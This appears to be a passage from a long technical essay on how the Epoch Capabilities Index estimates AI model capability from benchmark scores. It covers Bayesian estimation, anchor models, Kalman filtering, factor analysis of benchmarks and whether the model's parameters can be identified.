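| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. Scores of 20% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39 and 1.39, so they are 2.77/α points apart on the capability scale. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, new models would cross that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both close to 145, whereas WeirdML stays informative for longer.

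These slopes are too different for the Rasch model. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Under the Rasch model, the two factors would be the same.

The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives an intuitive reason for the difference. If all 1,000 questions in a benchmark are about equally hard, a model that reaches that level soon gets most of them right, so the curve is steep and the useful range is narrow. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly over a wide range, and only a few questions measure progress at any one level.

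Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The drawback is that the weight of a set of questions depends on how its makers package it. If they split a benchmark into two similar halves and published each under its own name, the same questions and answers would count about twice as much. The difficulty of the newest tests is also uncertain. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are.

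### From least squares to probability distributions

In the 2025 version, Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. The calculation takes a few seconds. To get an error bar for a model, they moved its capability away from the best value until the total error had risen by 5%. This shows roughly how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but the 5% is arbitrary, and the range has no stated probability of containing the true value. Least squares also gives a miss of 5 percentage points the same weight on every benchmark and at every score, although such a miss is far more surprising at 97% than at 50%.

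Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, dates a report on a new method to 4 November 2026. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the change gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown before anyone looks at the data, and combines it with the probability of the observed scores. The result is a posterior distribution, which a computer represents with thousands of random draws. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fits the scores reasonably well. Epoch AI publishes the mean of a model's draws as its ECI and the 5th to 95th percentile range as its 90% interval.

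The new version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which can only produce values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the actual score is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

so σ_b is the benchmark's noise level at an expected score of 50%. The prior for a typical benchmark centres on 0.1. At that level the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2.8 points at 98%. This is much more than the luck of individual answers, which would produce a standard deviation of 10 points only on a test of 25 questions. The noise level also has to cover differences in test procedure, and any skill or weakness that a model has on that benchmark in particular. Epoch AI estimates a separate σ_b for each benchmark, so that erratic ones count for less.

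Epoch AI uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, treating every value from −50 to 50 as equally likely on a raw scale where the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It learns the priors for the slopes and noise levels partly from the data, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. The ECI therefore pools information between benchmarks, but not between a model and its predecessor.

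With a flat prior, nothing constrains the estimate for a model that has only uninformative scores. A model that gets 99% on every test it has taken could be slightly or vastly better than those tests require. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

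The beta distribution can't produce perfect scores, so Epoch AI changes 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. With a noise level of 0.1 and an expected score above about 96%, the beta curve rises without limit as the score approaches 100%, so the exact cutoff matters. Raising it to 99.99% would make a perfect score favour an expected score of 98% over one of 96% three times as strongly as it does now. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, so the cutoff affects the frontier more than the rest of the scale.

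### Fixing the scale

The expected scores don't uniquely determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so the expected scores too. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. These are failures of identifiability in principle, like the lapwings' birth and survival rates, but they are harmless because an analyst can settle both by convention.

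Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. In the Bayesian version, Epoch AI makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1 during the calculation. It then converts each draw to the published scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

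The fraction is 0 in every draw if m is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 in every draw if m is GPT-5, so these two anchor models have no error bars. The Celsius scale originally worked in much the same way. While the freezing point of water defined 0 degrees, its value could not be wrong, though measurements of other temperatures could be.

However, the uncertainty about the anchors' scores moves into the other models' intervals. Suppose that in one draw the raw capabilities are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.0 for GPT-5 and 3.5 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 155. In another draw, the anchors are at 1.2 and 2.8. The newer model is still at 3.5, but its ECI is now 158.8.

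This effect grows with distance from the anchors. If errors in GPT-5's scores make the raw gap between the anchors 5% too large, a model whose true ECI is 170 comes out at 168.1, and so does every other model at that level. Two recent models can therefore have wide, overlapping intervals even when the data show clearly which is better. To compare them, an analyst should count the share of draws in which one scores higher than the other, because an anchor error affects both models within each draw.

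The anchors also determine how many points correspond to a year of progress. If Epoch AI had put 30 points between them instead of 20, the frontier would have risen by 21 points a year since September 2024 instead of 14, and models without reasoning by 9 instead of 6. The ratio of the two rates would be the same. Epoch AI therefore warns that the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

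Epoch AI may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks, although a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep them. Even with fixed anchors, old values move slightly whenever new results arrive, because every new score changes the estimated difficulties. Last year's chart may therefore not match this year's, even for models that nobody has retested.

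### When each model has few scores

Estimating a separate capability for every model adds an unknown for each one. This can bias the other estimates, and including more models does not remove the bias.

A test of two questions shows the problem at its worst. Suppose that question B is harder than question A by exactly 1, and that thousands of models take the test under the Rasch model. Models that get both questions right or both wrong tell us nothing about the difference in difficulty. Among the models that get exactly one right, the probability that it was A is

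$$\frac{e^{-\beta_A}}{e^{-\beta_A}+e^{-\beta_B}} = \sigma(\beta_B-\beta_A) = \sigma(1) = 73\%$$

The formula no longer contains ability, so an analyst who sees that 73% of these models solved A can calculate the correct difference of 1.

An analyst who estimates all the abilities and difficulties jointly gets a different answer. For a model with one correct answer out of two, the best-fitting ability is exactly halfway between the two difficulties. The fitted probability of solving A is then σ((β_B − β_A)/2). To make this equal 73%, the analyst must set β_B − β_A to 2, twice its true value. Testing more models would not help, because each one adds an unknown ability and only two answers to estimate it from.

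The calculation that gave the right answer is called conditional maximum likelihood in educational testing. For a test of any length, it uses the probability of a pattern of answers given the total S:

$$P(Y \mid S) = \frac{e^{-\sum_j Y_j\beta_j}}{\gamma_S(\beta)}$$

The denominator γ is the sum of the same expression over every possible pattern with S correct answers. Truong and Koyejo credit the Danish statistician Erling Andersen with developing the theory.

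The filter's conditional likelihood conditions each score on the earlier ones and keeps capability in the calculation. Rasch's version removes ability, so an analyst has to estimate the abilities separately once the difficulties are known. It also works only for the Rasch model. When the slopes are unknown, the unweighted total score no longer contains all the information about ability, so Epoch AI can't use this method for the ECI.

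Truong and Koyejo consider the bias of joint estimation small for tests with more than about 100 questions. Benchmarks often have more questions than that, but the ECI treats each benchmark as one observation, and the average model in Ho and colleagues' data has only about seven observations. The bias matters most for the measurement noise. Suppose, for simplicity, that every score were a direct reading of capability with a normally distributed error. The best-fitting capability for each model would be the average of its scores, and together the scores always lie closer to their own average than to the true value. Joint maximum likelihood would therefore underestimate the noise variance by a seventh with seven scores per model, and by a quarter with four, however many models there are.

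Priors help because they let the analyst average over all the values a model's capability might have, instead of fixing it at the best-fitting one. In the simple Gaussian case, averaging over a flat prior completely removes the bias in the noise variance. The correction need not be exact for the ECI, which has an S-shaped curve and beta-distributed scores, but the Bayesian version gets a similar benefit. Ho and colleagues' penalty acts like a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, but their method still picks the single best-fitting value for each model instead of averaging.

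Educational testers usually assume that abilities follow a bell curve across the population of students. That gives consistent estimates of difficulty if the assumption is right, but it would pull down the ability estimates of frontier AI models. Suppose that the models in the data have a mean ECI of 140 and a standard deviation of 12, and that a new model's scores put it at 166 with a standard deviation of 4. The bell-curve prior would lower the estimate to 163.4. Most of the models that define the curve are old, so a method that ignored release dates would pull the estimates for record-setting models towards those of older ones, which the flat prior avoids.

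### The static model as a limit of the filter

Because the filter and the static model differ mainly in the prior they use for a new release, one turns into the other as the process noise grows. Let z be the capability that a single benchmark implies, which is D + y/α when y is the score on the log-odds scale. The filter's estimate is an average of its forecast and these values, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

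$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat\theta^-/P^- + \sum_b \alpha_b^2 z_b/r_b}{1/P^- + \sum_b \alpha_b^2/r_b}$$

The forecast variance P⁻ is φ²P + q. As q grows without limit, 1/P⁻ shrinks to zero and the forecast drops out of both sums. The estimate then becomes an average of the model's own scores, as it would be under a flat prior.

The table reuses the strong flagship example, in which the forecast is 160 and the scores put the model at 166 with a standard deviation of 4. The variance of the previous estimate is again 4.

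| Process noise q | Gain | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 161.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 162.2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 164.6 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 165.8 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 1 | 166.0 | 4.0 |

If capability reverts to a trend, q can't exceed σ²/(2κ), so the shock size σ has to grow along with q. In the limit, a developer's last model doesn't help predict its next one. The match with the ECI isn't perfect, because the filter assumes normally distributed errors on the log-odds scale and Epoch AI assumes beta-distributed scores, but time plays the same role in both.

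Leaving dates out is therefore an assumption too. Taken literally, it implies that a company's next flagship is as likely to be far worse than its current one as to be slightly better, which is implausible. It also makes the estimates less precise. In the example, the static estimate has a standard deviation of 4, while the filter's has one of 2.4. To get the same precision from scores alone, evaluators would need 2.8 times as many benchmarks with independent errors. The filter helps less when a model has been thoroughly tested. If the static estimate had a standard deviation of 1.5, the filter would only reduce it to 1.3.

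The filter's extra precision is real only if its equation and variances are roughly right. If a discovery has just lifted a developer's models by 6 points, the filter's narrower interval is centered on an estimate that is almost 4 points too low on average. The static estimate is noisier but does not systematically understate such a jump.

An analyst who starts with static estimates can still apply a filter later. With a flat prior, each estimate summarizes only that model's own scores, so a filter can use it as a reading, as with the 166 in the example. Recovering the original readings from filtered estimates is harder because it requires every forecast and variance that the filter used. However, the published ECI values and intervals are not quite enough for filtering static estimates. The models have the same anchors and estimated difficulties, so they share some of their error, and the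 analyst would need the draws to account for that.

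## The case against a single capability scale

The filter and the static model use the same measurement equation, in which an AI model's score on every benchmark depends on a single number for that model, and each benchmark's difficulty and slope never change. Critics doubt that one number is enough, that it means the same thing from year to year, and that equal distances on its scale represent equal gains. Answering one of these doubts does not settle the others. For example, AI models could have a single general ability that has no natural unit of measurement.

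### How many factors there are

After the first principal component, an analyst can calculate a second, the weighted sum of scores that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every benchmark has a variance of 1, the variance of each sum is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues of K benchmarks add up to K. When all pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

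$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.71, the first component captures 77% of the variation. Later components always capture some variation, even if it is only noise, so analysts need a rule for which to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it captures more variation than a single benchmark has. Horn's parallel analysis shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, which destroys the correlations, and keeps only components with eigenvalues larger than those of 95% of their shuffled counterparts.

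Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arise. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, writes it as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where x is a model's scores, f its hidden abilities, L the loadings that link the two, and e the errors. Principal components have no error term, so they summarise noise along with ability. An exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading, whereas a confirmatory one sets some of them to zero beforehand to test a theory.

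Researchers who applied these methods to language models found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The labels are loose, since two deductive reasoning tasks barely load on the reasoning factor. The factors also overlap, and comprehension and reasoning have a correlation of 0.51. Kearns adds that the three-factor model fits much worse than social science standards usually require, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

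Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Factor models that grouped the tests into abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, did not fit acceptably. The factor model that did has a general factor behind every test, plus a smaller factor for specialist knowledge and reading and writing.

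Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 post by Greg Burnham, analyses the data behind the ECI. The second component of the data gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component are all Claude models from Anthropic, and GPT-5 scores lowest. In a parallel analysis, the component is only borderline significant.

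| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Variation captured by the general one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three, correlated | No general factor |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One general, one borderline | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

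The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on which tests evaluators chose, and this explains part of the disagreement. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of written questions or short programming problems, so no analysis of them could reveal a factor for vision. If a table contains only one vision test, a model's unusual skill at it looks like measurement error, but if it contains three, the same skill makes their scores move together and can show up as a factor.

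The choice of models matters too, because a common upward trend inflates correlations. Let R₁² and R₂² be the shares of variation in two benchmarks' scores that a straight-line trend in release date explains. If both trends rise and the scores have a correlation r₀ after the analyst subtracts them, the raw correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{R_1^2R_2^2} + r_0\sqrt{(1-R_1^2)(1-R_2^2)}$$

In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. This shared trend alone would give the two sets of scores a correlation of 0.58. Their actual correlation is 0.76, which falls to 0.47 after detrending.

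However, the trend does not create the general factor. When Krakauer subtracted it from all five benchmarks, every pairwise correlation stayed positive and the first component still captured 77% of the variation. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* finds a median rank correlation across 15 benchmarks of 0.79 within a field such as mathematics and 0.68 between fields. If mathematics tests correlate with coding tests almost as well as with each other, there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability. But these correlations were calculated without removing the time trend, which raises both figures.

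### What one number predicts, and what it misses

Supporters of a single scale can point out that it predicts scores well. For each benchmark, Ho and colleagues calculated R², the share of variation in scores that their one-number model accounts for. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They also refitted the model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median estimate of the pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 on the full data, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

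So the trend does not depend on a handful of benchmarks. But random subsets come from the same pool, and if that pool contains too much mathematics and coding, nearly every subset will too. The prediction errors also follow a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Google's Gemini models doing better than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Comparisons between developers' models therefore depend on the mix of benchmarks, even if the industry trend does not. In a filter, such specialisation would move several of a model's scores in the same direction, which violates the assumption that errors are independent.

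A single number could predict well for either of two reasons that Burnham describes. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but the difference matters for forecasting because in the contingent world the scores keep rising together only as long as developers keep funding progress on each skill. Burnham considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

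Kearns proposes instead that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. But size explains only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

In Kearns's structured capabilities model, an AI model's size can influence several hidden capabilities, which produce its benchmark scores with measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the structured model fits better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and it no longer has a dominant factor that stands in for size. It also predicts scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set better than a method that uses principal components.

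This is good evidence that a large first component can hide more specific abilities. It is less useful for tracking the frontier, because developers often don't publish model sizes. Krakauer found parameter counts for only 13 of 39 models. Solving more problems with larger models is also part of AI progress, so an index that removed the effect of size would omit some of the progress it was meant to measure.

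Some of the apparent specialisation may come from preparation for particular tests. When researchers gave 61 models the same extra training on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, the table of scores became almost one-dimensional. This suggests the models differ less in what they can learn than in what their developers have already taught them. Those differences in teaching still affect anyone who uses a model without training it further.

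### Four abilities instead of one

A version of the ECI from the summer of 2026 replaces the single capability scale with four axes, estimated for AI models and groups of human test-takers together. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and the science questions in GPQA Diamond almost impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of difficulty can describe both groups.

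Each test-taker m has four abilities, and each benchmark b has a positive loading on each of them. Apart from an allowance for guessing, the expected score is

$$\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The axes that emerge roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores far better than a one-axis version fitted to the same data.

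However, only 6% of the cells in its table contain a score, and the scores alone don't determine the axes, so repeated runs of the same calculation produced different axes. To make the runs agree, the analysts had to assume that human experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking those groups by months or years.

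The assumption about model families resembles the drift term in a Kalman filter, so the four-axis version brings back the prior about progress that the ECI leaves out. On the axis for older tests, this assumption is almost the only source of information about recent models, because nobody has run frontier models on the eight benchmarks that define that axis most clearly. The four-axis version shows that one dimension is too few for comparing people with machines, but because it relies on this assumption, it doesn't provide four independent measurements of the pace of progress.

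### Whether the factor stays the same

A fixed number of factors is not enough for tracking progress if what the general factor measures gradually changes. Krakauer looked for such a change by dividing the full set of 39 models into four periods and running a separate principal component analysis on each. The full dataset covers 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025 and comes mainly from developers' reports. Four benchmarks had enough scores for this analysis: GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects).

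| Period | Models with all four scores | Mean correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Adding GPQA Diamond gives 92% for the 2023–24 period and 77% for mid-2024, with seven models in each. Krakauer explains that developers first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far they had taken it. They then began to specialise through new designs, coding-focused training and long chains of reasoning.

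The 64% from the last four models means little, as Krakauer's own parallel analysis shows. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any connection between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, chance would produce that share more often. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models to test. In the seven analyses that were large enough, parallel analysis never supported a second factor.

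The earlier fall, from 92% to 77%, is based on more data, and Krakauer treats it as a real divergence between models. But with only seven or eight models, a fall in the correlation between any one pair of benchmarks from 0.90 to 0.73 is smaller than its standard error. Saturation could also produce the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as scores bunch together near the top, noise makes up more of the remaining differences, which weakens correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't changed.

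Two of Krakauer's other signs of change are less striking than they first appear. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills because the benchmarks have a mean correlation of −0.24 after the first component is removed. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so removing it leaves five numbers that add up to roughly zero. The mean correlation between such numbers must be about −1/4, whether or not any trade-off exists. Krakauer also reports that the general factor rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, entered the data. Two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so the weighted sum hardly changed.

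Krakauer therefore hasn't shown that the factor changed, but seven models per period are too few to show that it stayed the same. A filter with fixed loadings assumes that it stays the same. Suppose one skill improves by 10 points every year and another by 20, and an index weights them at 80% and 20%. The index rises by 12 points a year. If evaluators later favour tests of the faster-growing skill and the weights become 20% and 80%, the index rises by 18. Progress appears to have sped up by half, although neither skill has accelerated.

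In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) suspects that something similar happened in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the tasks those models do best. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

An outside measure could help check whether the factor has kept its meaning. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which rate models by task length. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a similar line based on GPQA Diamond alone. The combined scale therefore reflects something beyond its component benchmarks.

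The agreement can't rule out a drift in meaning, though. Both measures rise over time, which inflates the fit, and METR's tasks mostly concern software. Lewis also points out that METR's tasks combine very short software steps with longer, multi-step tasks. As models improve, the informative tasks shift from the short ones to the long ones, so both scales could bend at the same point.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can detect some changes in the mix of skills. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does better on mathematics than on other tests. But because Epoch AI scales these indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, they can show a sudden jump in one field, or a developer whose models improve relative to others, but not whether mathematics has advanced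 faster than software over several years.

### Whether distances on the scale mean anything

Even a single, stable factor might only rank models. According to Epoch AI, the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the scores show only which model is better, and that the spacing between them comes from Epoch AI's choice of curve.

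Let g be any function that preserves order, and replace each capability C with C′ = g(C). The expected score becomes

$$\sigma\left(\alpha_b\,[g^{-1}(C') - D_b]\right)$$

which is the same number as before. The curves have a new shape on the new scale, but every score is exactly as probable, so no amount of benchmark data can favour one scale over the other. An analyst can choose only by deciding what shape the curves should have.

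The table applies this to a frontier that gains 10 ECI points every year. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The hours column uses that estimate, with an assumed horizon of one hour at an ECI of 130. The last column is 10√((ECI − 120)/10).

| Year | ECI | Time horizon in hours | Square-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 10.0 |
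| 1 | 140 | 4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 150 | 16 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 160 | 64 | 20.0 |
| Yearly gains | 10, 10, 10 | 3, 12, 48 | 4.1, 3.2, 2.7 |

The models are in the same order in all three columns, but progress is steady in the first, accelerates in the second and slows in the third.

Mean reversion also depends on the scale. Suppose a developer is 6 ECI points above the trend when the trend is at 130, and half of this lead fades within a year. If the trend is then at 140, the developer is at 143. Measured in hours, the lead grows from 1.3 to 2.1 over the same year. Because the same lead can shrink in ECI points while growing in hours, the reversion speed κ has no meaning until the analyst has fixed the scale. Process noise depends on the scale too, because a variance that is constant in ECI points increases with capability in hours.

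The spacing of the ECI comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Ho and colleagues compared this curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and found that the two fit almost equally well (R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line). Going from 50% to 88% takes as much capability as going from 88% to 98% on the S-curve, but almost four times as much on the line.

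In practice, the choice of curve matters less than this suggests, because most models have middling scores on at least some benchmarks. Lewis concedes that another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture intact, and that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. There is also a case for preferring a scale on which dozens of benchmarks follow one simple curve over one on which they need complicated curves. Simplicity is a sensible reason to adopt a scale as a convention, but it doesn't show that equal steps on it are equal gains in capability.

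Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, but someone still has to decide whether hours or their logarithm should count as capability, because Ho and colleagues' straight line relates capability to the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis notes that METR's 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Adding more axes doesn't help either, because the spacing of each ability in the four-axis ECI also depends on an assumed curve.

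The objection has limits, however. On a new scale g(θ), the pace of progress is

$$\frac{d\,g(\theta)}{dt} = g'(\theta)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

If the pace of change in θ suddenly doubles, it also doubles on any smooth rescaling g(θ). This is because θ is the same just before and just after the change, so g′(θ) is the same too and cancels from the ratio of the two paces. A gradual acceleration, however, can become a straight line on a different smooth scale. The size of a sudden change can also depend on the scale if the scale bends at that moment, as it might when evaluators switch to new tests.

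Delays between developers are even less sensitive to the choice of scale. If one company reaches a given level of capability eight months after another, the gap is eight months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

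## Whether the parameters are identifiable in principle

If one factor drives every score, its scale is fixed, and the filter's equations are correct, then whether the scores can reveal the persistence φ, the process noise q and the measurement noise r is a question of algebra. An analyst with scores from an endless series of a developer's models would know the exact distribution of the scores. If different parameter values imply that same distribution, the analyst can choose between them only by using outside information or making an assumption.

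### Three covariances and three unknowns

With one benchmark of known difficulty and slope 1, one release per quarter, and a trend that the analyst has already subtracted, each reading y is the deviation x of capability from its trend, plus independent noise v. Here P is the long-run variance of x, whereas in the filter's equations it was the uncertainty of an estimate. Each quarter the deviation keeps a fraction φ of its old value and gains a shock with variance q, so its variance stays constant only if P = φ²P + q.

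The readings are normally distributed around zero, so their autocovariances determine the whole distribution. The autocovariance γ_h is the average product of two readings h quarters apart:

$$\gamma_0 = P + r, \qquad \gamma_1 = \varphi P, \qquad \gamma_2 = \varphi^2 P$$

Noise enters only γ₀, because the errors in two different readings are unrelated and their product averages zero. The real deviations carry over from one quarter to the next and shrink by the factor φ each time. The analyst can therefore solve for everything:

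$$\varphi = \frac{\gamma_2}{\gamma_1}, \qquad P = \frac{\gamma_1^2}{\gamma_2}, \qquad r = \gamma_0 - P, \qquad q = (1-\varphi^2)P$$

If the autocovariances at lags 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0.8 and 0.64, then φ is 0.8, P is 1, r is 1 and q is 0.36. Half of the variance in the readings comes from the hidden factor, and the rest is measurement noise. With quarterly releases, a φ of 0.8 gives a κ of 0.89 per year, so a lead shrinks by half in about nine months.

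The solution depends heavily on γ₂. If γ₂ were 0.40 instead of 0.64, with the variance of the readings and the covariance between neighbours unchanged, φ would be 0.5, P 1.6, r 0.4 and q 1.2, which is more than three times the original process noise. Covariances at longer gaps provide a check on the model. In the original example, γ₃ should be 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512, and any other value would mean that the equations are wrong.

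The argument still holds when release dates are uneven. Two readings a time h apart have covariance P exp(−κh), so if the covariances at gaps h₁ and h₂ are c₁ and c₂, then κ = ln(c₁/c₂)/(h₂ − h₁), and P and r follow as before.

This algebra separates the part of a reading that carries over to later releases from the part that doesn't. That is close to separating real change from error, but not identical. If one model is exceptionally good at a benchmark's tasks and its successor isn't, the calculation counts that real ability as noise. It also counts an error that lasts for several releases as capability.

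### Capability that never reverts

A random walk has no long-run variance, so the analyst has to work with the changes between successive readings. Each change is the drift plus w_t + v_t − v_{t−1}. Apart from the drift, which is simply the average change, the changes have

$$\text{variance} = q + 2r, \qquad \text{lag-one covariance} = -r$$

and no covariance at longer gaps. The lag-one covariance is negative because a lucky score makes one change too large and the next too small. In the example of the quarterly flagships, where q was 5 and r was 16, the variance is 37 and the covariance is −16. An analyst who knew only those two numbers would recover r = 16 and q = 37 − 32 = 5. A positive covariance would imply a negative r, which is impossible, so the analyst would have to give up the random walk, perhaps for a model in which the rate of progress moves too.

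That model, with its moving slope, has a third variance, ω², for the quarterly change in the rate. Here the analyst has to take differences twice. With one quarter as the unit of time, the changes in the changes have

$$\gamma_0 = \omega^2 + 2q + 6r, \qquad \gamma_1 = -q - 4r, \qquad \gamma_2 = r$$

The last equation gives r, the middle one then gives q, and the first gives ω², the variance that describes acceleration. ω² is therefore identifiable in principle if the shocks to capability, the shocks to its rate and the measurement errors are all independent. With finite data, it would be hard to detect. For example, if q is 5, r is 16 and the yearly rate of progress wanders with a variance of 4 per year, ω² accounts for 0.06 of a total variance of 106.

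### A test for larger models

Solving such equations by hand becomes impractical as a model grows. Barraquand and Gibaud let computer algebra do it. They start from the spectral density of the readings, which describes how their variance divides between slow and fast fluctuations and contains the same information as all the autocovariances together. For a mean-reverting state with noise, it is

$$S = \frac{-\varphi r\,s^2 + \left(q + (1+\varphi^2)r\right)s - \varphi r}{-\varphi\,s^2 + (1+\varphi^2)\,s - \varphi}$$

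where s stands for the frequency, as e^{iω} with ω the frequency in radians. Once common factors are gone, the coefficients of the powers of s contain everything that the data can reveal about the parameters. In this case φ can be read from the bottom line, then r from the outer coefficients of the top line, and q from the middle one.

Barraquand and Gibaud avoid solving for the parameters by differentiating each coefficient with respect to each parameter and putting the derivatives in a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent ways the coefficients respond to the parameters. If the rank equals the number of parameters, any small change in them would alter the distribution of the data. If it is lower, the parameters can change in some combination without altering that distribution.

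| Model | Parameters | Rank | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mean-reverting population, counted with error | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| The same, with correlated process and measurement errors | 4 | 3 | How the variation divides between the two variances and their covariance |
| Lapwings, with only adults counted | 5 | 4 | Birth rate and first-year survival, known only as a product |
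| Polar bears moving on drifting sea ice | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Two interacting species, both counted | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Two interacting species, one counted | 6 | 5 | The individual interactions and the process noise |

The last row matters for AI because capability may interact with something that no benchmark measures, such as a developer's skill at producing training data. In the ecological version, you could identify the measurement noise from unlimited counts of one species, but not the process noise.

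Earlier methods often checked only the expected values of the readings, which can give the wrong answer. Barraquand and Gibaud describe a system of three linked compartments in which all three flow rates are identifiable if the analyst knows the size of the random input. If the analyst has to estimate that size too, there are four parameters but the rank is still three, so the four can't all be identified.

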